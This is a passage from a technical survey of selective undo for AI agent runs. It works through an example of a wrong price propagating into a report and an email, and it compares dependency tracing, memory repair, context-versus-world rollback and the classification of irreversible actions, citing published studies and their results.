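| Step | Repeat every recorded call | Ask the model again for every step | Recompute only the affected steps |
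|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Report | Gives 20,000 again | Should give 25,000 | Should give 25,000 |
| 4. Typo fix | Same as before | May be missing | Kept |
| 5. Currency field | Same as before | May differ | Kept |
| 6. Email | Sends the wrong figure again | May send a new report without mentioning the old one | Waits for a decision about the email already sent |
| 7. New test | Same as before | May be a different test | Kept |

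Recomputing only the affected steps gives the best result and produces a correct report, which no inverse could do. But the model may change more than the figure when it rewrites the report, so somebody still has to read the new version.

The new wording also matters if people have edited the old report. Suppose the user rewrote its second paragraph before noticing the wrong price. The replay would need to apply that edit to the new report, whose second paragraph may be about something else. This is the flood-fill problem in a document. The safest response is probably to show the user both versions and let them place the edit.

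## Finding which later steps depend on the bad one

To recompute only the steps that the wrong price affected, the system must identify them. A rewind doesn't require this, but all the other methods do, whether the user is choosing steps to copy to a new branch, looking for errors that remain after an inverse is applied, or deciding what to replay.

### Cascading undo in editors and design tools

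*Modeling Dependencies for Cascading Selective Undo* (Cass and Fernandes, 2005) proposes undoing the dependent steps along with the chosen one. Suppose a programmer creates a class called "Car" and then gives it a method called "fillTank". Undoing only the first step would leave the method without a class, so Berlage's mechanism would not allow it. Cascading undo would remove the method too, and continue undoing steps until the program reaches a meaningful state. The user would get feedback on the cascade and could override it. In a 2006 study by Cass, Fernandes and Polidore, people who had to undo something without guidance tended to undo the dependent steps as well.

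The dependencies come from a model of the task that someone writes in advance in Little-JIL, a language for describing work processes. The model is a tree of steps with two kinds of dependency. In a control dependency, one step has to finish before another can start. In a data dependency, one step passes its output to another through their shared parent. Cass and Fernandes mainly use control dependencies to determine which other steps to undo. If the undone step is the first child of a sequential parent, whose children must run in order, the program undoes the other children too. The children of a parallel parent have no fixed order, so undoing one need not affect the rest.

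How much work this saves depends on the history model. If the model puts all seven steps of the revenue run in one sequence, undoing the price would also undo the five later steps, as a rewind would. If it puts the price, the report and the email in one sequence and everything else on parallel branches, undoing the price would also undo only the report and the email.

Some dependencies don't appear in any model. Suppose a designer renames class X to Y and later creates a method called "addYListener". Undoing the rename should change the method's name too, but the connection may exist only in the designer's mind. Cass and Fernandes set this case aside as an AI problem.

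*Undo for anyone, anywhere, anytime* (O'Brien and Shapiro, 2004) describes Joyce, an undo service that works across applications. Each application reports its actions and the constraints between them, such as one action causing another, and the user can add links between actions in different applications. To undo an action, Joyce finds its transitive closure, meaning every action that depends on it directly or indirectly.

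The same calculation works on the revenue run. An arrow leads from each step to the steps that used its result:

$$1 \rightarrow 3, \qquad 2 \rightarrow 3 \rightarrow 6$$

Steps 4, 5 and 7 have no arrows. The program starts with a set containing only the chosen step, then adds every step that an arrow reaches from the set until there are none left to add. The set grows from $\{2\}$ to $\{2, 3\}$ and then to $\{2, 3, 6\}$ (the price, the report and the email). The program doesn't add step 1, even though the report used its sales forecast, because it follows arrows only forwards.

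Joyce rejects an undo if the cascade includes an action that it can't undo or compensate for. It would therefore leave the wrong price in place unless the email program offered a compensating action. Joyce also has a "fix" command, which replaces an action and re-runs those that depend on it, but the email could block that too. This rule is safe, but it means one email can prevent a file from being corrected.

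Both designs rely on somebody declaring the dependencies. *Supporting Process Undo and Redo in Software Engineering Decision Making* (Zhao, Brun and Osterweil, 2013) describes tools that record them while a developer works, in a graph of which steps used and produced each version of a file. After the developer changes an early decision, the system can redo the later tasks that are still consistent with it. The case study covered one kind of refactoring, and the developer had to follow a predefined process. Agents usually decide on each step as they go, so they have no predefined process that could supply the dependencies.

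### How agent systems obtain a dependency graph

A log shows the order of an agent's steps, but not what each step relied on. *GRADE* (2026), which proposes a common graph format for agent runs, therefore grades each dependency by how it was determined. An observed dependency is visible in the log, as when a step edits a named file. A declared dependency comes from extra logging of what each step reads and writes. All others are inferred under a stated assumption, the weakest being that every step used every earlier step.

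*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) uses declared links for workflows such as booking a trip. The system stores triples $(o_i, o_j, c_{ij})$, each meaning that operation $o_j$ depends on operation $o_i$ under the condition $c_{ij}$. If a flight booking fails, SagaLLM follows these links to find the hotel and train bookings it should cancel. Conditions can also combine several links. For example, a hotel booking in Cologne might require either a train or a flight there, so cancelling the train would not affect the hotel if the traveller also had a flight. A plain graph can't express this, so a system using one would cancel the hotel unnecessarily.

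Travel bookings suit this approach because people know in advance how one booking depends on another. For less predictable tasks, the agent can declare the dependencies itself. In *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a dependency graph before it makes a batch of tool calls, so that independent calls can run at the same time. The researchers trained it with a graph of 50,011 tools. Language models had voted on how pairs of tools were related, labelling 43,087 dependencies as required and 104,416 as optional. But a graph of tools shows only which tools can use another tool's output, and a plan contains only the dependencies that the agent expected.

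Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrails*, reconstruct the graph afterwards from an ordinary log. Their program first collects the identifying strings in each tool's response, such as file names, web addresses and record numbers. If a later call mentions one of those strings, the program adds a dependency:

$$e_j \rightarrow a_i \quad \text{if} \quad K(e_j) \cap \text{refs}(a_i) \neq \varnothing \ \text{ and } \ j < i$$

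Here $K(e_j)$ is the set of strings that identify an output of step $j$, and $\text{refs}(a_i)$ is the set of strings referenced in call $i$. The program then looks for weaker evidence, such as shared values or search terms, and stores these matches only as candidates. A language model reviews the draft graph and suggests changes, which the program accepts only if they refer to real steps and are consistent with the order of events. The user can see whether each link came from an exact match, a weaker match or the model.

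Matching can miss real dependencies or find false ones. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026), a comparison of how different models use tools, gives rules for rejecting false matches. A value must first have become available through the earlier call, so one that the user had already supplied doesn't count. Coincidental matches don't count either, such as a common date or a short number, like a price of 20, that appears in many results.

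In the revenue run, exact matching could easily give the wrong cascade. The program links steps 2 and 5 because both name the settings file. It misses the link from the price to the report because the report contains 20,000 but not the file's name or the price of 20. The table compares this result with the correct graph and with the assumption that every step used all the earlier ones.

| Source of the graph | Price to report | Report to email | Price to currency field | Steps in the cascade |
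|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each step really used | Linked | Linked | Not linked | 2, 3, 6 |
| Exact matches of file names | Missed | Linked | Falsely linked | 2, 5 |
| Every earlier step | Linked | Linked | Falsely linked | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |

Undoing the middle row's cascade would remove a good currency field and leave the wrong report in place. A language model reviewing the graph might well notice that 20,000 is 1,000 times 20, but no one knows how often it would catch such links in practice. Wu and colleagues marked 234 true dependencies by hand in ten logs. They call their first results promising and say the field still lacks a proper benchmark.

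Another approach starts from a later action and asks a model to find its source. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the model to pick the original source and skip steps that only repeated it or carried it out. Distinguishing the source from those steps can matter a great deal in long runs. In one example from *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), a benchmark for this task, an instruction in the agent's stored memory was the main cause of a later disclosure, and the tool calls in between only led up to it.

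A user could ask this question about every step after the bad one, but the prompt allows only one answer. The report has two sources, the forecast and the price, so it looks unaffected if the model's answer is the forecast. *Auditing Agent Actions* also describes its "causal source" as a working label, not a finding about what happened inside the agent's model.

### Dependency-guided repair of faulty memories

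A system can avoid much of this guesswork by recording what the agent uses while it runs. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, do this for agents with persistent memory, which carries facts from one session to the next. A wrong memory can affect the agent's claims, tool calls and answers, and can also lead to new wrong memories. Once somebody has identified the faulty memory, the repair has five stages:

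1. *Build the graph.* The system links the user's messages, the stored memories and the agent's steps, using records of which sources each step cited and what it produced.
2. *Trace the effects.* It finds everything that the links reach from the faulty memory. Coming later in the log is not enough.
3. *Check for independent support.* A step that used the faulty memory may also have a clean source, in which case its result can stay.
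4. *Plan the rollback.* The system deletes the faulty memory, marks the unsupported steps as invalid and selects those that could affect the final answer. It also quarantines any unsupported memory that still contains a detail found only in the faulty one.
5. *Replay selectively.* The agent repeats the selected steps in their original order, using the repaired memory.

The third stage separates this method from an ordinary cascade. Let $F$ be the faulty memories and $A_0$ everything that the second stage reached. A claim, plan or other checkable step $v$ has independent support if at least one of its direct sources $p$ satisfies

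$$p \notin F \cup A_0,$$

and $p$ is not just a message from the user. One clean source is enough, even if it supports only part of the result. Wang and colleagues give the example of a plan that sets both a destination and a budget, which survives if a clean source supports the destination alone.

This rule would fail on the revenue run. If the wrong price were a faulty memory, the system would still keep the claim that revenue is 20,000, because the sales forecast from step 1 is a clean source for it. A stricter rule could require clean support for every part of a result, but the records would then have to show which source supports which part.

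The researchers tested the method with GPT-4o on 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support. They planted the errors and identified the faulty memories for each repair method. In the table, a failure recurs if the agent goes wrong again when it answers the same message with the repaired memory.

| Repair method | Correct answer after repair | Failure recurs | Steps replayed | Model calls |
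|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency-guided repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | 12.3% | 5.7 |
| The same, without the support check | 88.0% | 26.5% | 15.4% | 6.5 |
| The same, but replaying most steps | 84.0% | 7.1% | 75.5% | 24.0 |
| A language model judges what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 21.7% | 9.8 |

The full method fixed more answers than the language-model judge and used 42% fewer calls, but its repairs were less likely to last. Most recurring failures involved outdated memories that the agent should already have deleted or updated. Replaying most of the steps nearly solved this problem at about four times the cost, so the method's selection had evidently missed steps that mattered later. The support check slightly reduced the number of correct answers, but it saved some work and protected good memories. Without the check, the system lost 1.4% of its good memories.

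Wang and colleagues also measured how well each method identified the affected claims, using the F1 score, which falls below 1 when a method misses affected claims or flags unaffected ones. The graph scored 0.566 and the judge 0.946. Removing the support check, which makes the system invalidate more claims, lowered the graph's score to 0.507. So most of the extra claims must have been sound, which suggests that tracing alone invalidates too many.

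The graph did better than the judge on 50 harder cases, most with several faulty memories, reversing the earlier result. It scored 0.669 to the judge's 0.369, and repairs based on it produced a correct answer in 68% of cases, compared with 26% for the judge. Neither way of finding the affected claims was therefore reliably better. All of this also assumes complete records, and Wang and colleagues warn that missing links let errors through and false links cause unnecessary repairs.

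### When the whole context may have influenced a step

In a painting program, a later command can depend on an earlier one only through the picture. With an agent, the wrong price can also influence later steps through the context, and better records of tool calls can't rule this out.

Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, make this precise for a related problem, in which an agent has to forget something it has read, such as a home address. They call this execution-state unlearning. It succeeds if the agent then behaves exactly like one that never saw the information. They describe the run as a series of states

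$$R_t = F(R_{t-1}, o_t),$$

where $R_t$ includes the agent's context, working memory and cached calculations after step $t$, and $o_t$ is whatever the agent observes at that step. The run has $T$ steps, and the unwanted information first appears at step $\tau$. Two lemmas follow:

- *Prefix sharing.* Up to step $\tau - 1$, the real run is identical to the run without the information, because both start in the same state and receive the same observations.
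- *Taint.* From step $\tau$ onwards, every step reads a state that contains the information or something computed from it. To certify a later result as independent, one would have to prove that the model didn't use those parts of the state. Without a way to attribute influence at that level of detail, only the results from before step $\tau$ can be certified.

Yao and colleagues conclude that exact forgetting can require recomputing at least $T - \tau + 1$ steps. The bad step in the revenue run is the agent's own action rather than something it read, but the argument still applies because the action entered the context in the same way. With $T = 7$ and $\tau = 2$, the agent would have to redo six steps and could safely keep only step 1. Requiring strict certainty therefore leads to the same result as linear undo.

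One of their experiments demonstrates this hidden influence. An agent chose between two nearly equivalent service providers after the user had withdrawn an earlier objection to one of them. Agents that had never seen the objection avoided that provider 32% of the time. When the researchers deleted the objection from the agent's stored memory, or told the agent to forget it, the agent avoided the provider every time. When they removed the original text from the session but kept the agent's own notes, the agent avoided it 80% of the time. The agents never gave the objection as a reason, so searching their answers would not have revealed its influence.

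Yao and colleagues' method restores the state from before the information arrived and replays what followed. It matched a full restart in every test while recomputing an average of 133 tokens instead of 1,235. Most of this reduction came from reusing the clean beginning of the run, since a restart that also reused it needed only 202 tokens. The rest came from not recomputing later turns that were unrelated to the information. The researchers had added and labelled those turns themselves, so the system didn't have to discover that they were independent. The extra reduction disappeared when there were no such turns.

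Users often don't need proof that a later step is independent of the bad one to decide whether to undo it. Someone can check the typo fix in step 4 by reading one word, and if the word is right, it doesn't matter what else was in the context when the agent fixed it. The taint lemma matters more for decisions that are hard to check. If the agent had also chosen a cheaper supplier because the product seemed to sell for only 20, the choice might look reasonable and contain no trace of the price, so an undo based on a graph of tool calls would keep it.

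In practice, systems accept some of this risk. *CausalFlow* (2026) presents a method for finding and repairing the step that made an agent fail. Its formal model treats each step as dependent on all earlier ones, but its implementation follows only links recorded during the run, such as the one between a tool call and its response. This keeps far more work than the strict assumption would, but it misses any influence that the agent's software didn't record.

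### Judging each step separately or following the graph

Even with a correct graph, a system has to decide what to do with each affected result. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) studies this decision when a user changes a request partway through a task. The agent can keep an earlier result, patch it with a small repair, or discard it. It keeps a result only if the result doesn't depend on anything that changed and the agent also keeps all of the result's inputs. In the revenue run, the report is a good candidate for a patch, since a new figure and a few related sentences may be enough.

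The graph can also contain alternative producers, which are other steps that could supply the same input. If the company's price list also gives the price, the agent could rebuild the report from that list. Chowdhury's planner chooses the combination of kept, patched and new results that meets the revised request and takes the least work. In Wang and colleagues' support check, by contrast, a second source is a reason to leave the old result alone.

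In one of Chowdhury's examples, an agent searching for hotels has filtered the results by location and then by rating. The user then asks for a hotel near the airport instead. The location filter is now out of date, and so is the rating filter, because the agent applied it to hotels in the old location. A model that checks the rating filter by itself wrongly keeps it, because the user's wishes about ratings haven't changed.

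Chowdhury proves that no fixed rule that looks at one step at a time can avoid this problem. Two tasks can each have a second step that uses the result of the first. In one task, the user's change affects the first step, so both results are out of date, while in the other it affects neither step. The second step looks the same in both tasks, so the rule must treat it the same way. Keeping its result is wrong in the task where it is out of date, and discarding or patching it wastes work in the other.

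The alternative is to ask a model once what has changed, then have an ordinary program trace the effects through the graph. Chowdhury compared the two approaches on 188 artificial task graphs, along with a third in which the model still judged each step but could see what had happened to that step's inputs. The table shows the share of the possible savings over restarting that each approach achieved, with the number of outdated results it wrongly kept in brackets.

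| Model | Judges each step alone | Also sees the state of its inputs | Classifies the change once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28% (30) | 52% (2) | 100% (0) |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% (0) | 60% (17) | 100% (0) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4% (1) | 15% (0) | 100% (0) |

In the middle column, the models had all the information they needed but recovered only part of the savings. These models are old, and current ones would probably do better with the same information, but the proof still applies to any model that sees only one step. With perfect judgement but no option to patch, only to keep or discard, the savings fell to 76%.

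Other tests were less one-sided. On travel-planning tasks where users phrased their changes indirectly, classifying the change once achieved 90% of the savings, compared with 44% for judging each step. But on tasks where one completed goal had changed, GPT-4o achieved 98.5% of the savings by judging each step separately, though it kept one outdated result by mistake.

A user who points to the wrong price has already identified what changed, so undo only has to follow the graph. However, the perfect scores depended on graphs that were correct by construction, because each step's governing constraint was on record. If an agent's software fails to record a dependency, the program will keep a bad result without warning. Chowdhury suggests treating any step with undeclared dependencies as dependent on everything, which is safe but reduces the savings.

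### Measuring missed and false dependencies

Whether selective undo can be trusted with agent logs depends largely on the share of real dependencies that a graph misses and the share of its links that are false. These studies don't establish either number for ordinary runs. A system should probably accept quite a few false links to avoid one missed link, because a false link usually leads to some repeated work, while a missed link can leave a wrong report in use after the user believes the problem is solved.

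Missed links also compound along a chain, so a graph that looks accurate link by link can still produce a poor cascade in a long run. If a program finds each real link independently with probability $r$, it finds a step at the end of a single chain of $L$ links with probability $r^L$. With $r = 0.9$, the cascade would include the email, two links from the price, 81% of the time, and a step five links away only 59% of the time.

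Measuring these rates requires logs in which the true dependencies are known. People can mark the visible ones by hand, as Wu and colleagues have begun to do, but they can't see what influenced a model. To find those influences, researchers could replace one step and re-run the later ones, as *CausalFlow* does. They would correct the wrong price in many re-runs and leave it unchanged in many others as a baseline. If the agent fixed the typo equally often in both groups, the price probably had no effect on the fix. If it chose a different supplier much more often after the correction, the graph should link the price to the choice of supplier, even if the log shows no link.

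The logs should come from real work with mistakes that nobody planted, and should include long runs in which the agent chose its own steps. A low rate of missed links would justify undoing a cascade after a brief review. If the rate were high, the graph would still help a person decide which steps to inspect first, but rewinding would be safer whenever inspecting the remaining steps took longer than redoing them.

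## Keeping the agent's context in line with the restored world

An editor's undo restores only the document, but an undo tool for agents can restore the world state, the agent's context, both or neither. The table shows four ways to rewind the revenue run to just before step 2. In all four, the client still has the email with the wrong figure.

| What the tool restores | What the files hold | What the agent will believe about the price | What it will believe about the report |
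|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Price of 20, wrong report | It is 20 | Finished and sent |
| World only | Price of 25, no report | It is 20 | Finished and sent |
| Context only | Price of 20, wrong report | Nothing until it reads the file, then 20 | Not yet written |
| Both | Price of 25, no report | Nothing until it reads the file, then 25 | Not yet written |

If the tool restores only the world, the agent may calculate its next report with a price of 20, because it has no reason to look the price up again. If it opens the settings file and finds 25, it may conclude that its change was lost and make the change again.

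Restoring only the context is arguably worse. Before the restore, the context at least showed the change from 25 to 20, so the agent could have traced the error. Afterward, 20 looks like the company's own price. Restoring both makes the context match the files, but the agent loses its record of the email and of the mistake it should avoid repeating.

Coding tools such as Claude Code mostly leave this choice to the user, although Anthropic says the file rewind in its Agent SDK always leaves the conversation unchanged. The *Checkpoints* documentation for Cline, another coding agent, suggests restoring only the files if the conversation is still productive but the edits broke something, only the conversation if the edits are good, and both to start over. This helps users decide which half went wrong, but restoring only one half still creates a mismatch that the agent has no information about.

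### When the record and the world disagree

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov and colleagues measured the effects of such mismatches. One experiment used the grid-filling benchmark AgentCE-Bench. The researchers took 319 saved states in which an agent had committed a wrong value and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over for up to 24 steps. The wrong value was always still in the grid, and only the record of earlier steps differed. The score is the share of the next two or three unfinished squares that ended up correct, counting a wrongly filled square as unfinished.

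| Record given to the new agent | Squares right at the end |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1% |
| Unedited, plus an empty note | 50.6% |
| Unedited, plus a note naming the error and giving the correct value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had set the correct value | 43.7% |

The rewritten record contained the right answer, yet agents did worse with it than with no edit. This may be partly because an agent doesn't go back to a square it seems to have filled correctly. About two thirds of the loss fell on other squares, however, and the researchers have no explanation for that part. The truthful note and the rewritten record may also have produced different results because the note arrived as a user's message, while the false value appeared in the agent's own action.

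A further test gave the agent only part of the note. Saying only that a value was wrong made no detectable difference. Giving only the correct value raised the score by 11.7 points over the unedited record, compared with 16.5 for the full note. For the revenue run, this suggests that "the price is 25" would help the agent more than "the price of 20 was a mistake".

The other main experiment is closer to undo. In each of 65 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, the researchers paused an agent just after its first successful change to a database. They either kept the change or removed it. Separately, they either kept the success message or replaced it with an error message stating that no data had changed. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then completed the whole task, over 1,040 runs.

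| | Message reports success | Message reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change removed | 28% | 45% |
| Change still there | 49% | 38% |

The 28% success rate is for runs where the world was restored but the context was outdated, the same mismatch that a files-only restore creates. Correcting a single message raised success to 45%, close to the 49% for runs where the change and the message were both intact.

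The opposite mismatch, a false report that a change had failed, also did harm, partly because agents repeated work. When the original change had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added an exact copy in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success. The effect of the message clearly depended on the state of the database in six of the eight models, and less clearly in a seventh. GPT-4o mini showed no such pattern.

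The researchers created these mismatches themselves, so the results don't show how often they occur in practice. Only the error message described the state of the data, so it differed from the success message in more than accuracy. The change they removed was also generally useful, so a good agent would make it again, whereas a user who undoes the wrong price wants the agent to leave it undone.

### Restoring both and keeping a note

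*AgentRewind* describes a system that avoids the mismatch by saving the context and files together each time the model makes a decision. The agent gets two extra tools. One lists earlier checkpoints, with a summary of what happened after each. The other returns to a chosen checkpoint and requires the agent to write a note about what it has learned, such as a theory that turned out to be false. The system then restores the context and files, and adds the notes from all rewinds to the context. It takes the retained steps from the log instead of running their commands again. The only files it can restore are those in the agent's working folder.

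The researchers tested the system on MettleBench, their own set of 82 long engineering tasks. Each task has a hidden checklist, and after a failed submission the agent learns only the first requirement it missed. A run fails after five consecutive submissions that miss the same requirement. With GPT-5.4, agents completed 87.8% of the tasks with AgentRewind, 78.0% by restarting with a record of earlier failures, and 62.2% by carrying on. The researchers also removed one part of the system at a time, which let them cover all four combinations of context and world.

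| What a rewind restores | Does the agent keep a note? | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (the agent carries on) | No | 62.2% |
| World only | Yes | 65.9% |
| Context only | Yes | 43.9% |
| Both | Yes | 87.8% |
| Both | No | 51.2% |

Restoring only the context did much worse than never rewinding, even though the agent had its note. Restoring only the world helped very little. More surprisingly, a complete rewind without a note (last row) also did worse than never rewinding, presumably because the agent repeated mistakes it no longer remembered. These comparisons come from one model on one benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the agent already solved 78.7% of the tasks without rewinding, and the full system raised this only to 83.1%.

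In one task, an agent had to repair an astronomy library and catalogue its image files without changing six that were deliberately broken. A wrong setting made the catalogue program overwrite the broken files. An agent that carried on tried to recreate them but couldn't match the originals. Restarting brought the files back but discarded the finished repairs, and none of 26 new attempts met every requirement. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the point just before the catalogue step, kept the repairs and its note about the setting, and completed the task.

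### Carrying a lesson forward without outdated claims

A free-form note can carry a claim that the rewind has made false, such as "the report is finished". Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, address this by separating the agent's current state from what it can reuse. The agent's current state goes back with the checkpoint. A memory outside the checkpoints survives, and it has four parts:

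- the goal of the task
- what the agent has learned about how its environment works
- what earlier attempts achieved, stored as history
- why the latest attempt failed, and under what conditions

If an observation depended on an action that the rollback undid, the agent should check it again before relying on it. After a rewind to before step 2, the agent could keep the sales forecast of 1,000 units in memory, but not the claim that the price is 20. It could also record that the last attempt failed because it used the wrong price.

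The email fits this scheme less well. The memory would store it as something an abandoned attempt achieved, but the client still has it. An agent that acts outside a sandbox would need to know which of its past achievements were still in effect after the rollback.

The method also determines when to roll back and how far. A reviewer, which uses the same model as the agent, checks the run at varying intervals or when the agent asks for help. If the reviewer decides on a rollback, a selector looks for the latest checkpoint that doesn't contain the cause of the failure, so the agent keeps as much good work as possible.

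The researchers tested three models on household tasks, science experiments and general questions that require tools. With the method, the average success rate was 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points higher than with the best alternative for each model. On the science tasks with DeepSeek-V3, they also tested the method with each half removed in turn.

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 67.9% |
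| Rollback without the lesson | 69.4% |
| Lesson without the rollback | 70.5% |
| Both | 76.8% |

As with AgentRewind, combining rollback with a lesson worked clearly better than using either alone. But rollback without a lesson did no harm here, perhaps because a separate reviewer chose when to use it. The lesson alone can sometimes be enough. On the general questions with Qwen3.8-27B, a method that used only reflection on mistakes beat the full system by 2 points.

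In both studies, an agent rewinds its own work because it is stuck, and it discards everything after the checkpoint. A user who undoes one step usually wants to keep the later ones and acts after the agent has finished, when the log may show no failure. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about selective undo. They support restoring the world and the context together and telling the agent what went wrong, but neither study tested removing step 2 from the context while keeping steps 4, 5 and 7.

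### Undo requests for long-term memory

A wrong fact can also survive in an agent's persistent memory. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory system that users can roll back by asking, in ordinary language, to return to when a certain fact was true. Every time the agent stores something, the system saves a copy of the whole memory and a short description of what changed. To handle a rollback request, it searches the descriptions by keyword and by meaning, combines the two rankings, uses another model to reorder the best matches, and restores the copy it finds.

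The system picked exactly the intended copy for only 20.5% of requests on one benchmark and 33.4% on another. Even so, restoring a copy worked better than asking a model to ignore what it had seen. With a restored copy, three small models scored between 31% and 39% on the first benchmark's questions about the earlier state. They scored between 14% and 21% when they received the full history and an instruction to answer as if the rollback had happened, and below 3% with the instruction but no change to the memory. Larger models would probably follow such an instruction better, but these results are a reason not to rely on one alone.

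Restoring a whole memory rewinds everything in it, even when the user asks to undo only one change. Some test requests took the form "undo the update about" a particular fact. Suppose an agent stores the wrong price, then the client's preferred currency, then the name of a new contact. Undoing the price restores the copy from before all three, so the agent also forgets the currency and the contact. ChronoMem then deletes the later versions, so the user can't return to them if the system restored the wrong one. *EvoUndo* (2026), which tests undo for changes to an agent's own software, counts a full rollback as a failure when it loses valid later changes.

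Su and colleagues chose whole copies so that the memory would be consistent as of a single moment. Like any rewind, restoring a copy also removes later memories that the agent derived from the wrong price.

### The context that selective undo needs

None of the four combinations provides the context that selective undo requires, because each either keeps or removes everything after step 2. The table shows what the agent should know once the price is back at 25 and before it rewrites the report.

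| Step | If the tool keeps the context | If it restores the context to before step 2 | What the agent should know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Price | Changed to 20 | No record | The user reversed the change, and the price is 25 |
| 3. Report | Finished | No record | Its revenue is wrong |
| 4, 5 and 7. Good steps | Done | No record | Done |
| 6. Email | Sent | No record | Sent with the wrong revenue |

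The dependency-guided repair by Wang and colleagues comes closest to this. When it replays part of a run, it gives the agent the results of unaffected steps as fixed text. It withholds each invalid claim until the agent has produced a replacement, so later steps can't rely on the invalid one. People can still inspect quarantined memories, but the agent can't retrieve them. This lets the agent keep its good work without treating the faulty results as facts, provided its log shows which sources each step used.

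A simpler tool could edit the existing context in three ways.

*Deleting the record of step 2* removes the clearest statement that the price is 20. But the number may remain in the model's reasoning, in the text of the report, or in the output of step 5 if the agent displayed the settings file. Any of these could still influence the agent, as the leftover notes did in Yao and colleagues' experiment. The tool must also clear the model's stored calculations for the deleted text, because *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026) found that they could still change an agent's decisions. After the deletion, the agent has no record that the user rejected the lower price, so it may lower the price again.

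*Marking step 2 as undone* leaves the record in place but corrects its result. The nearest test is the AppWorld experiment, where telling the agent that the change had not taken effect raised success from 28% to 45%. However, that message reported a failure, and agents often retry failed steps. With the change removed, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the request in 91% of runs after the failure message, compared with 55% after the success message. GPT-5.5 showed no detectable difference. A mark should therefore make clear that the user reversed the step on purpose.

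Even a clear mark leaves the text of the bad action in the context. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied very small models just after one of their tool calls had failed. The estimated probability of repeating the call rose from 0.06 to 0.54, mostly because its text was in the context, and labelling it as a failure made little difference. However, according to Pakhomov and colleagues, when Gumaan let the agents run, they repeated the failed call most often after the software had deleted it and let them retry from a clean context. The largest of these models had 1.7 billion parameters, so current agents may behave quite differently.

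*Adding a notice at the end* keeps the whole record and adds what has changed since. After a rollback, Planarian, the branching system by Guo and colleagues, adds a notice of the rollback and the restored state's label. It leaves the old context alone to avoid interfering with how the agent summarizes it. This method is easy to add to an existing agent, and the model's provider can reuse its stored calculations for everything before the notice. However, the context then contains both the old claim and its correction, and a later summary might keep only the old claim.

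The truthful note in the AgentCE-Bench experiment helped, but the error was still in the world. AgentRewind's results offer a more direct comparison because the world was restored in each case. Agents completed 65.9% of tasks when the old record was kept and a note was added, 51.2% when the abandoned steps were deleted without a note, and 87.8% when they were deleted with a note. Deletion and a note may work best together, at least when every deleted step is unwanted.

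None of these experiments compares all three edits after a selective undo. For the revenue run, a sensible starting point would be to replace the result of step 2 with a statement that the user restored the price to 25, mark the report as out of date, leave the good steps unchanged, and add a notice about the email. Researchers could test this with Pakhomov and colleagues' method by freezing an agent after step 7, restoring only the price, and giving the agent differently edited records. They could then count how often the agent wrote a report with revenue of 25,000, left the price unchanged, and kept the good steps.

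## Actions that cannot be reversed, only compensated or delayed

Document editors mostly left saving and printing out of the undo history. If someone prints a letter and then presses undo, the editor reverses their last edit, but the printed page remains. This causes few problems, because the user works mainly on the document and decides when to print it. An agent's task is often to book a trip, pay an invoice or email a client, so a history without these actions would omit the steps that matter most.

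### Exact reversal, compensation and irreversibility

Exact reversal restores everything that a step changed. For this, *Can You Undo It?* requires a complete record of the earlier state and the authority to restore it. It also requires that nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state, and an action can stop meeting this requirement after it happens. In the revenue run, undoing step 2 could have been an exact reversal until the agent emailed the client a figure based on the wrong price.

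Compensation leads to an acceptable state that differs from the original, as when someone cancels a ticket and pays a fee. An action is irreversible if nothing can recall it or adequately make up for it, such as deleting the only copy of some data. The table compares the four classes that Zhai and colleagues use with the five in *Can You Undo It?*

| Kind of action | Zhai and colleagues | *Can You Undo It?* |
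|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing, such as reading a file | Idempotent | R0, no effect |
| Has an exact reversal | Reversible | R1, restorable |
| A further action can reach an acceptable state at a limited, known cost | Compensable | R2, compensable |
| Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | No separate class | R3, hard to recover |
| Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | Irreversible | R4, irreversible |

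The two schemes classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction. *Can You Undo It?* puts any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, since deleting or correcting a message doesn't make the reader forget it. The better classification depends on what was wrong with the email. A correction repairs most of the harm from a wrong revenue figure, but it would do nothing if the agent had sent one client another client's confidential prices.

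*Can You Undo It?* includes a registry, drafted with AI assistance, that classifies 536 agent tools. Of the 203 that have some effect, it lists 115 as irreversible and 31 as restorable. One of the researchers reviewed those 31 with suggestions from an AI and kept only one as restorable. The review wasn't independent, but it suggests that claims of exact restoration often depend on unstated assumptions. The registry counts tools, not how often agents use them, so its figures are compatible with Anthropic's finding that most agent actions are reversible.

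Zhai and colleagues argue that no planner or model, however good, can avoid having to compensate for a step that has already happened and turns out to be wrong. This follows directly from their definitions. They also try to predict how often this problem arises. They expect a run of $n$ actions to include at least $(1-\rho)n$ that are compensable or irreversible, where $\rho$ is the share of the task's available tools that are idempotent or reversible. This holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. If one tool in ten sends email, the formula predicts at least ten emails in a hundred steps, but a real agent might send only one, at the end.

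### Restoring the old state without losing later work

*Can You Undo It?* also reports experiments on whether common ways of undoing a change work. In the first, an agent edited a file, and sometimes someone else edited it afterwards. The researchers tried three ways to remove the agent's edit, and each gave the same result in all four versions of the file.

| What happened after the agent's edit | Put back the whole saved file | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Three-way merge |
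|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restored | Restored | Restored |
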